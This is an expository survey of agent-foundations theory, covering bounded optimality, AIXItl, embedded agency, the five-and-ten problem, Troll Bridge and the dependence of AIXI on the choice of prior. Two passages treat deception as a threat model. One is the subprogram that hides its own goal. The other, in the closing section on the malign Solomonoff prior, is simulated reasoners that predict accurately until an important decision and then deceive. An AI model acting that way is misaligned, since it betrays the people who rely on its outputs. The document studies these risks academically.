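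Under this looser standard, one program can be optimal for every deadline. This universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In the three-rule example, no rule finishes within 1 second. The 2-second rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second rule is best for 8 seconds, so the universal program runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule.

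On the original machine, these runs end after 2, 4 and 11 seconds, so the 7-second rule always finishes too late. The program's value is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, well below the 0.25 of the best sequence. On a machine four times as fast, the runs end after 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds, and the value is

$$0.2\times0.95+0.5\times0.725=0.5525.$$

At every moment, the universal program on the fast machine has an answer at least as good as any the original machine could have produced by then. It therefore does at least as well as the best program on the original machine, whatever the distribution of deadlines. But the best program for the fast machine has a value of 0.5775, and the universal program falls about 4% short of that on the same hardware.

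The factor of 4 comes from the doubling. Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds end after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. Just before 31 seconds have passed, the longest completed run is 8 seconds, slightly over a quarter of the elapsed time. Russell and Zilberstein introduced this schedule in 1991, and *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) credits Zilberstein and colleagues with the proof that no schedule has a better worst-case factor.

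Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, report that a correct prediction of the deadline reduces the factor to 2 without weakening the worst-case guarantee, but a tiny error in the prediction can push it back to almost 4. Given only the deadline's probability distribution, a scheduler can achieve an average factor of about 2.77.

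The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. A signal at the deadline is enough, but there is no signal when each second of running time lowers utility. Someone then has to set a target quality for the program, which depends on how much utility each second takes away.

### AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI

Hutter approached the problem of limited computing from the other direction, starting with AIXI. His theory measures how much data an agent needs but not how long it calculates. He illustrates this with messages encrypted by RSA, a widely used cipher whose secret key consists of two large prime numbers. A short program can recover the primes from the public key, so AIXI needs very little data to learn to decrypt the messages, even though that program is extremely slow.

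Hutter compares his computable agent, AIXItl, with all programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ computing steps per cycle of one action and one percept. He rejects a simple way to build such an agent, which is to limit AIXI's mixture to environments that short, fast programs can compute, because the result would be guaranteed to beat only agents that plan by brute force. A brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

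AIXItl searches through programs for agents instead. With each action, a candidate program must also output a number, the total future reward that it claims to expect. A program could win by exaggerating, so AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never claim more than their expected reward under AIXI's mixture. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all strings of a chosen length $l_P$ and find those that prove that some program never overrates itself. Keep these programs.
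2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a time limit on the rest. If a program does not answer within $t$ steps, its claim for that cycle is 0.
4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far and take the action of the one with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Hutter calls this a "best vote". The highest claim wins even if every other program outputs a different action, and a different program can win in each cycle.

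The proof search happens once and takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps. Each cycle then takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$ steps, because there can be about $2^l$ programs and each may run for $t$ steps. If programs were limited to 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, and each ran for only a microsecond, a single cycle would still take around 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years. Hutter expects a direct implementation to be possible for toy problems at best.

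An agent like AIXI can be computable without limits on program length and running time. Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, needs no time limit because he models environments in programming languages in which every program terminates. He avoids the length limit with exact real arithmetic, which computes a number digit by digit and so can handle a sum over infinitely many programs. His agent can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but computability is a much weaker property than feasibility on a real machine.

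Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any rival that has a short enough proof, but he compares programs by the rewards they claim. Suppose program A has an expected reward of 0.9 but can only justify a claim of 0.3, while program B has an expected reward of 0.5 and can justify a claim of 0.4. AIXItl follows B because its claim is higher. Hutter doubts that very capable programs could produce good actions without some form of justification, but he concedes that the justification might not translate into a provable estimate. He also notes that a program may have to take over in the middle of another program's plan, like a chess player finishing a stranger's game.

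AIXItl is not bounded-optimal, because it needs about $2^l$ times as much computing time as the programs it competes with. One could treat $2^l$ as the speed-up factor $k$ in the asymptotic definition, but Russell and Subramanian value that definition only when $k$ is not enormous. Their universal program needs a factor of only 4 in the example because the designer already knows the quality of every rule, whereas AIXItl has to search for good programs and prove that their value estimates are sound.

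### What the proofs take as given

Russell and Subramanian define a machine as a fixed interpreter that runs the agent's program. If the machine changes, the program may no longer be optimal. In the three-rule example, the sequence that is best on the original machine is worth 0.4375 on a machine four times as fast, where the best program is worth 0.5775. The theorems therefore do not cover an agent that acquires more computing power, or one that rewrites its own program, as a Gödel machine does. Hutter likewise fixes $t$ and $l$ in advance.

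The designer also has to know how likely each environment and each deadline is. When deadlines are spread evenly over 10 seconds, running the 5-second rule alone is worth as much as running it after the 2-second rule. If the deadlines all fall within the first 5 seconds, the sequence is still worth 0.12, but the 5-second rule alone is worth nothing. The theorem about learned rules does not remove this assumption, since Russell and Subramanian leave the learning of running times and deadline distributions to future work. AIXItl uses AIXI's mixture instead of a known distribution, so it depends on the choice of universal prior.

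Russell and Subramanian's constructions also require each episode to start afresh, whereas AIXItl does not. A letter in the wrong bin reduces utility somewhat but has no effect on the next letter. This lets them treat each episode as a separate decision, but it excludes tasks in which one mistake ruins everything that follows. They acknowledge that an agent's learning may change the situations it meets later, and that little is known about such cases.

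In both theories, the environment affects the agent's program only by supplying percepts. A letter cannot damage the mail sorter's chip, and nothing else in the building can slow the program down or alter it. Russell and Subramanian account for the time that computation takes, but they keep the Cartesian boundary around the program. Orseau and Ring later removed that boundary in a definition that combines Legg's measure of intelligence with Russell's bounded optimality.

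## The case that an agent must be modelled inside its world

A real mail sorter runs on a chip that can overheat, and anyone in the building might replace its software. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognize that outside events can alter its computer or memory. They therefore define, in three steps, the best agent for a world that contains the agent.

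### From a bounded agent to a pattern in the world

Orseau and Ring start with an agent on a limited machine, much like Russell and Subramanian's. The agent has $\tilde l$ bits of memory, which must also hold its code, and $\tilde t$ computing steps per cycle. Each cycle, it outputs an action and the program that will run in the next cycle, so it can rewrite itself. The environment is a universal mixture, as in Legg's measure, weighted by what people know about the real world. Only the agent can change its program, and the environment receives only the agent's actions.

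The next step moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs. The environment may keep the proposal, change a few bits or erase the agent. The model no longer needs separate channels for actions and percepts, because the environment can write an observation straight into the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring call this a space-embedded agent. Unlike AIXI and AIXItl, it can in principle predict that its programmers will give it a new sensor or faster code. But a device outside the world still runs its program, instantly and without using any resources.

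In the last step, the environment runs the program too. Nobody has to set a time limit any more, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets, and the agent may be able to improve its own hardware. The best space-time-embedded agent is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

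Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, the longest the programmers are prepared to write. At later steps, $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the world contains, which may grow beyond $\tilde l$ bits. The term $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world produces these contents, given all the earlier ones. The utility function $u$ scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, with the weights summing to 1. The final $V$ is the value of everything that comes later.

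AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step because AIXI chooses at every step. Orseau and Ring's formula has a single maximum, over the initial program, and the world then runs without further maximization. They conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are also part of the world.

They illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose each step has 1% less weight than the one before. If the agent stays where it is and has a 1% chance of losing its heart at each step, its value is about 0.50. If it spends the first step moving to a sheltered spot, survives the move with probability 0.8 and is safe from then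 on, its value is 0.8. The second design is better, and neither program needs to represent the utility function.

Putting the code inside the environment also rules out one kind of optimality theorem. Orseau and Ring observe that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Because such an environment reads the agent's code, two programs that behave identically and differ only in a line that never runs can receive opposite rewards. That is impossible when the environment has access only to actions. So no agent does as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run. The agent has made no mistake here, whereas the usual obstacle to such guarantees is a trap that the agent might have avoided.

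An agent can still be best on average. An environment that singles out one program has to encode that program, so a universal prior gives the environment very little weight if the program has no short description.

The definition also avoids a difficulty about self-reference. All computing has physical effects, so when an embedded agent calculates the results of its actions, the calculation also affects those results. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the value of each initial program is calculated and the program with the highest value is chosen, which handles self-reference as well as it needs to. Demski and Garrabrant object that this requires a superintelligent designer who looks at the world from outside. An agent in the world has no such position, and the definition gives it no method of reasoning. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein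 and Soares (2014) describe one way its reasoning can go wrong. In their logical model, a self-modifying agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment can put off an important task forever.

### Four features of an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant ask how the agent itself should think. They list four features that their embedded agent, Emmy, has and AIXI lacks, and associate each with an area of research. They warn that the features overlap.

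Emmy has no well-defined input or output channels. Decision theory normally starts with a function from actions to outcomes and picks the action with the best outcome, but Emmy has no such function. If her world contains a copy of her, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, it isn't clear whether she is choosing for one body or two.

She is also smaller than her world, but even with more memory she might not be able to model it accurately, because her model is part of the world and can change it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping the route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so that no map of any size can be accurate.

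Emmy can reason about and improve herself, so she may build a successor that is more intelligent than she is. She has all the power while she is deciding what to build, but afterwards the successor's greater intelligence gives it the advantage. She needs to be confident that it will pursue her goals, although she can't follow all its reasoning. The successor has to learn those goals from Emmy, who is inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem robust delegation.

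Finally, Emmy consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and those parts can work against her. If she wants to save the world and creates a subprogram to raise money for that purpose, the subprogram may suggest plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. She could also create such a subprogram by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that pursues its own goal and has a reason to hide it.

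Limited computing power makes several of these problems worse, but it does not seem to cause all of them. Demski and Garrabrant's main example of the difficulty with choice involves an agent that knows everything about its world and has plenty of time to think.

### Five dollars or ten

The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the program that represents the world. That program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5. If the search ends without one, it takes the 10.

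This looks safe, because taking the 5 is never the better choice. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can express arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$. With $\Box$ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem reads

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

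Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose $P$ is provable.
2. Then the agent's search turns up a proof that 5 leads to more money than 10, and the agent takes the 5.
3. The world pays out 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
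5. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The formal system contains both source codes and can carry out this reasoning itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid and $P$ is true, but the part of $P$ about the 10 is true only because the agent doesn't take it. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent found the proof by searching longer.

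In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a reader objects that an agent hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement isn't trying to maximize anything. The objection applies better to a simplified version of the problem than to Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which considers all nine combinations of $x$ and $y$. But they admit to cheating slightly, because their agent needs a proof to take the 5 but takes the 10 by default. If the agent instead looked for the shortest proof of any such statement and took whichever bill the statement favored, it would take the 10, because the ordinary proof that 10 is better is very short.

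That success is fragile because it depends on the lengths of the proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* considers a world that runs a long calculation before paying out the 10. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, recommends the actions that an agent would earlier have committed itself to.) The ordinary proof must include this calculation, which makes it much longer. The spurious proof doesn't need the calculation and stays about the same length, so an agent that checks short proofs first may find the spurious one first.

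The underlying problem is how to define what would happen if the agent did something else. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. Any other action is logically impossible, and in formal logic everything follows from an impossibility. Probability theory gives no answer either, because the expected reward given an action with probability 0 is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

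Soares and Fallenstein also describe a design that does take the ten dollars. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. A proof that the agent won't take some action would not mislead this design. Suppose the formal system could prove such a thing. Then it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from an impossibility. The agent would take that action, which contradicts the proof, unless it had already found another action that provably leads to the best outcome.

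This repair works, but only in limited cases. It requires an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, and it fails when chance affects the outcome, because then there may be no definite outcome to prove. The design can also misjudge programs other than itself. If it evaluates a program that always outputs "low", it may conclude that "medium" would be the program's best output, only because the program never produces it.

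### Uncertainty and random exploration

An agent on real hardware can never be certain what it will do, which removes the division by zero but doesn't make the answers sensible. Suppose an agent has to choose between two paths and, if working properly, would gain 5 on the left or 10 on the right. It is confident that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it would go right, malfunction and lose 100. Its expected reward given that it goes right is therefore −100, so it goes left, as it expected to.

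Demski and Garrabrant give a version of this example without numbers, and add that spurious proofs can remain a problem when the agent is uncertain. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case. Wyeth replies that his embedded variant of AIXI never divides by zero, because it gives every finite history nonzero probability. He leaves open what happens as the probability of an action approaches zero.

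The agent could instead try each action occasionally at random and learn from the results. This works if it plays many similar games and can't predict when it will experiment, since it then gets real data about both bills. But the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, and taking the same action as a policy may have different consequences. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might pay off because the interviewer can't foresee it, but an agent that steals by design won't be hired, because the interviewer can see that in its code.

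*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) proves a general limit that applies even though the agent is uncertain about its choice. In one example, an agent chooses among ten closed boxes, and a predictor can calculate how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each one. The predictor puts the only prize in the lowest-numbered box to which the agent gives a probability of at most 10%. Such a box must exist because the ten probabilities add up to 1. The agent can work out where the prize is, but by its own estimate it has at least a 90% chance of choosing a different box. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI's rewards can depend on its actions but not on how likely it thought it was to take them. Hoang doubts that any agent inside its world can count on this being true of its own rewards.

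Another proposed repair is the chicken rule, under which an agent that becomes certain it won't take some action immediately takes it. If the agent's logic is consistent, it can never be certain of its choice in advance, which blocks the spurious proofs. *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the rule fails. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses only because of the chicken rule, a troll blows up the bridge, and the outcome is worth −10.

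Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. If it crossed anyway, it could only be because of the chicken rule, not the expected reward, so the troll would blow up the bridge. This shows that if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the agent refuses to cross. It would refuse even if the explosion reduced its reward by only a millionth of a unit, because it regards the explosion as certain. Random exploration fails in the same way if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. One kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it discovers the proof and stops.

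No one expects to meet such a troll, and a simple reinforcement learner that initially expects to gain from crossing will cross. The problem arises for agents that reason logically about themselves. *Troll Bridge* leaves their designers with a dilemma, because dropping the chicken rule brings back the spurious proofs, which are a much more common problem.

People have no trouble taking the ten dollars, but no existing theory explains how they do it. Demski and Garrabrant are not predicting that intelligent machines will fail to take it. The problem looks easy from outside because whoever describes it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, leaving a gap where the agent goes. Demski and Garrabrant think that making this separation is most of the difficulty, and Emmy has to make it from inside the world.

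### How much to ask of a theory

Defenders of AIXI accept much of this criticism but disagree with the critics about what kind of theory should come next. Wyeth and Hutter agree that a generally intelligent machine should presumably know that it exists in the universe and that its computations obey the laws of physics. Hutter also co-wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which criticizes standard reinforcement learning theory for treating agents as decoupled from their environments.

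Wyeth and Hutter concede that Orseau and Ring's final model, in which the agent is some bits on the environment's tape, seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. But they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. This objection is serious, since Orseau and Ring derive no theorem about how their best agent behaves and acknowledge that we know far too little about $\rho$, which represents our universe. They also allow that for narrow AI their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it leaves the agent's actions implicit in the workings of the world. AIXI's boundary between agent and environment is unrealistic, but it made the convergence theorems possible.

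Wyeth replies that Demski and Garrabrant set a very high standard. An embedded agent has limited computing power, so a complete theory would have to describe an agent that runs efficiently on real hardware. That theory would come close to giving an optimal program for every machine, and would therefore explain how to build superintelligence. Wyeth thinks it would have to solve everything except alignment, and one might hope that alignment would follow from it. If that is right, it is hardly surprising that AIXI falls short of this, and nobody else has such a theory either.

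Demski and Garrabrant's position is more modest in that they say the answers they want don't need to be runnable. They compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist who studies a program too slow to use in order to understand faster ones. But they can't ignore computing limits altogether, because being smaller than the world is one of Emmy's four features.

Wyeth proposes studying an agent that is inside its world but has unlimited computation, because some problems, such as the possibility that the environment corrupts the agent's code, seem to have nothing to do with computing power. He recognizes that this project may not be well defined. In a world with limited computing, every agent is limited too, so the theory might not describe any possible agent. Letting the computing power of the agent and the world grow without limit may not help, because the result could depend on how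 fast the agent's grows compared with the rest of the world's. His essay is part of a series, *AIXI Agent foundations*. The series proposes to state each informal objection to AIXI rigorously within AIXI's own theory, in the expectation that many of the faults can be repaired there or never arise in practice.

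## Whether the guarantees survive a free choice of prior

AIXI's prior depends on a universal machine, and the definition of AIXI allows any universal machine. Leike and Hutter made this objection to AIXI rigorous in 2015, when they studied what happens if the machine is chosen badly. Their results hold even if we accept the Cartesian boundary and assume that the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses.

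### Why a predictor can live with any machine

Two universal machines can assign very different probabilities to the same string. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million coin tosses. The machine almost certainly has no short program for this string, so it assigns the string a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Müller then builds a second machine that prints the string if its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, the second machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the first machine would. The second machine is also universal, but it assigns the same string a probability above 1/2.

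Such disagreements have a limit. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that every string $x$ satisfies

$$c\cdot M_U(x)\le M_V(x)\le C\cdot M_U(x),$$

where $M_U(x)$ is the probability that the prior based on $U$ gives to $x$. A predictor with an unsuitable machine therefore pays a fixed penalty, however long the sequence. The penalty can be huge, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes the resulting error bounds as finite but arbitrarily large. But the data keep coming whatever the predictor says, and enough data outweigh any fixed penalty.

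An agent can act in ways that keep it from getting the data it needs. The agent with two levers never tried the right one because its prior gave too little weight to the hypothesis that this lever yielded a high reward. Choosing a different universal machine can change that weight, and an agent that never pulls the lever can't learn that the weight was misleading.

### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

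Leike and Hutter's simpler construction is for an agent that chooses between two actions and acts for $m$ steps. Their machine reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step. When a step's bit is 1, the environment receives the opposite of the action the agent chose. Each bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so both actions have the same effect on average.

In the box with two buttons, left and right now each have an expected reward of 1/2, whatever weights the two hypotheses have. The agent learns nothing from the first press about the second, because a separate bit scrambles each press. Every policy is optimal under this indifference prior, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The construction is rather artificial, since the machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and the theorem no longer holds if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer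 planned.

The dogmatic prior also works for agents that live forever. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and let $\xi$ be the usual mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ would, as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ pays 0 forever. They then combine the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

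The result is a legitimate universal mixture. The definition, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses for prediction, requires only that the weights are positive and sum to at most 1, and that a program can approximate them from below. The weights in $\xi'$ meet these conditions because $\xi$ already includes every hypothesis.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.05, or 10/11 and 1/11 of the total. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same percepts, so no observation can change this ratio. If the agent deviates, $\nu$ contributes nothing and $\xi$ contributes at most the maximum value of 1 times its share. Deviating is therefore worth at most

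$$\frac{0.1}{1.1}\approx 0.09.$$

If the agent follows $\pi$, its expected value under each part equals the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$. Whenever that value is above 0.1, the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one.

Suppose that doing nothing gives a reward of 0.2 at every step and any other action would give 1. Once the mixture predicts a reward of about 0.2 for doing nothing, AIXI does nothing from then on. On-policy convergence still holds, since AIXI correctly predicts the 0.2 it receives. AIXI can try something else only if the expected reward from doing nothing falls close to zero, because it then has little reward to lose. Leike and Hutter stress that this is a problem for Bayesian agents in general when the prior weights can be chosen freely. The ergodic case covered by Hutter's self-optimizing theorem is an exception.

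### What happens to the optimality results

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI nearly equivalent to any computable policy $\pi$. With discounting by $0.99^k$, 99% of the weight falls on the first 459 steps. These steps have only finitely many possible histories, so one can choose an $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\pi$'s expected value under $\xi$ after every one of them. AIXI then copies $\pi$ for 459 steps, and its value stays within 0.01 of $\pi$'s in every environment.

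This makes the Legg-Hutter score depend on the choice of machine. If $\pi$ is a computable policy with almost the lowest possible score, the version of AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ also scores close to the minimum on the original measure. Changing the measure while keeping AIXI fixed can also give AIXI a low score. Leike and Hutter consider an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every policy that starts with AIXI's first action, including AIXI itself, scores at most 0.001, and every other policy scores at least 0.999.

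By the same method, any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score close to the maximum. For a given machine, AIXI's score is still an upper limit for superintelligence, but without a reason to prefer one machine, the limit does not show what kind of behavior earns a high score.

Under some priors, AIXI can even do worse than random guessing. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each wrong one, an AIXI that is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, while random guessing earns 1/2. The agent's mixture can learn the sequence from its percepts, but the agent doesn't use this knowledge because the prior attaches a severe penalty to giving the right answers.

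A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it.

1. The two policies must behave differently somewhere, so there is a first history, reachable under both, after which they take different actions.
2. Construct a "buddy environment" for $\pi$. It reproduces the percepts of that history. If the agent then takes the action that $\pi$ would take, it pays 1 forever, and otherwise it pays 0 forever.
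3. Up to that point, both policies collect the same rewards. Afterwards, $\pi$ gets the maximum and the rival gets nothing.
4. So the rival does worse than $\pi$ in the buddy environment, which contradicts the assumption.

The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because it contains only a finite list of percepts and one action. It also needs only finitely many states, so the property is trivial for much smaller classes of environments too. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the machine. They allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of machine.

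### Can the bad machines be ruled out?

Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. *From AGI to ASI* argues that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice", because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. Those principles favor short descriptions but don't specify the language in which to measure their length. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they lack a definition of "natural" that doesn't depend on first choosing a machine.

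Hutter had suggested using a machine with a short compiler on some reference machine, where a compiler is the extra code one machine needs to run another's programs. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short compilers in both directions. Müller's second machine fails this test because the first machine needs the million-bit string to run the second's programs, although the second needs only one extra bit to run the first's. The indifference prior fails it for long lives because its machine needs $m$ extra bits to run ordinary programs.

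The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, its machine needs at most $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits to run ordinary programs, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon=0.1$. To run the dogmatic machine's programs on an ordinary machine, a compiler has to describe the policy $\pi$, the value of $\varepsilon$ and the reference machine. "Do nothing" and 0.1 have short descriptions, so only a very strict limit on compiler length would exclude a machine that keeps AIXI idle at a modest reward. Someone would still have to choose the reference machine, but a limit would be more effective against the most extreme cases, because making AIXI obey $\pi$ after every possible history of 459 steps may require a tiny $\varepsilon$ and therefore a long compiler.

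Müller tried to do without a reference machine by studying a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to the machine that responds to the remaining input as the current one would after reading that bit. Müller expected the walk to reach unnatural machines rarely, because they are hard to imitate. If the walk spent a fixed long-run share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural the machines are.

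No such shares exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines in which the $i$-th turns into the next with probability at least $1-2^{-i}$. The chance of following the chain forever is at least

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots\approx 0.289,$$

so the walk may wander off and never return. Some restricted families of machines do have long-run shares, but Müller shows that no family is uniquely natural. Any computable one-to-one relabeling of the output strings turns a suitable family into another that is equally suitable. Relabeling amounts to changing a data format, such as listing the velocities of gas particles before their positions instead of after. Müller infers that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity.

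Averaging over machines doesn't help either. Young proves that mixing the priors of all universal machines, with any permissible positive weights, yields the same class of priors as choosing a single universal machine. The choice of weights replaces the choice of machine, and some weights produce a dogmatic prior.

Another response is to accept the bias and choose it well. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) argues that a universal agent should be biased towards our world. That is sensible advice for building an agent, but it makes the standard depend on what the agent's designers already know. Records of what happened when other agents acted could also rule out many threats before the agent starts, though not those that take effect only after the records end.

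*Realism about the external world* defends a stricter rule for its own theory, counting as predictions only claims that hold for every universal machine. Applied to AIXI, that rule would keep on-policy convergence and discard most claims about what AIXI does. Even for prediction, the agreement between machines may have little practical use. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) points out that people answer the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to convergence between priors, and the charge of incomputability by appealing to computable approximations. The two answers conflict because the approximations do not always converge.

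Adding exploration is the only remedy supported by a theorem. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which makes a Bayesian agent stop exploring before it has corrected its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible on the history it produces, whichever machine defines its prior. But BayesExp is a different agent from AIXI, and its experiments can lead it into traps, parts of the environment it can never leave.

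### Simulated reasoners inside the prior

The defenses so far concern machines that somebody has rigged. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even an ordinary universal machine may give a harmful prior, because some of its short programs simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument at length.

Suppose an AI uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record. A straightforward program simulates our universe and then picks out one camera on one planet, and specifying that camera may take many bits. Another program simulates a different, simpler universe and reads its output from an easily described place in it. If intelligent life evolves in that universe, its inhabitants may work out that their world has a short description and so carries weight in universal priors elsewhere. They could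 then simulate worlds in which someone relies on such a prior, and arrange for the easily described place to show what the camera would record. The program doesn't need to specify the camera, because the inhabitants find it by reasoning.

The program's inhabitants would output accurate predictions for a long time, so the program would keep its weight as less accurate programs lost theirs. At an important decision, the inhabitants could switch to a false prediction that serves their own goals. The switch adds nothing to the program's length because it results from their reasoning.

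Xu estimates that a suitable universe might take 16 bytes to specify, including the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. A more cautious range is 10 to 1,000 bytes, while the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information. The universe's inhabitants could also target only the situations that matter to them, which Xu guesses would be between one in a million and one in a billion universal machines, and one in a thousand decisions. Together, these guesses give them an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits over a program that cannot specialize.

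Solomonoff's theorem does not rule out such an attack, because it limits the number of errors but not their timing. If the true source takes a megabyte to describe, the limit is about 8 million errors.

Cohen objects in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* that the inhabitants cannot know how their world produces output, because nothing inside the simulation depends on what the machine writes on its output tape. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. No observation helps the inhabitants choose among the $3^{80}$ possibilities. Christiano replies that they can ignore the rules they can't influence and send their message through many of the others at once. He adds that the straightforward program has the same difficulty, since very few output rules would read off a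 particular camera in our world. Cohen was not persuaded that trying to influence the output gives the inhabitants any advantage.

Their interests might also conflict and cancel out. Xu answers that a single simple universe may dominate for any given machine and decision. If a hundred universes have equal influence, each could act with 1% probability.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth explains that he at first rejected the argument on different grounds. He held that if the best available prior implies that we may be in a simulation, we should take that seriously, and that calling the result an attack is misleading. He partly changed his mind because the universal prior ignores the fact that any predictor is a physical object. Under that prior, the data might just as well come from the inside of a star as from a robot's camera, so a program must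 use bits to specify the camera. Simulators who care only about decision-makers avoid much of that specification, so their advantage comes from a defect in the prior.

Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing worlds they will never see. Every important moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypothesis, although slowly. Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's reply that the simulators could keep restarting their simulations from the latest undisturbed state. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

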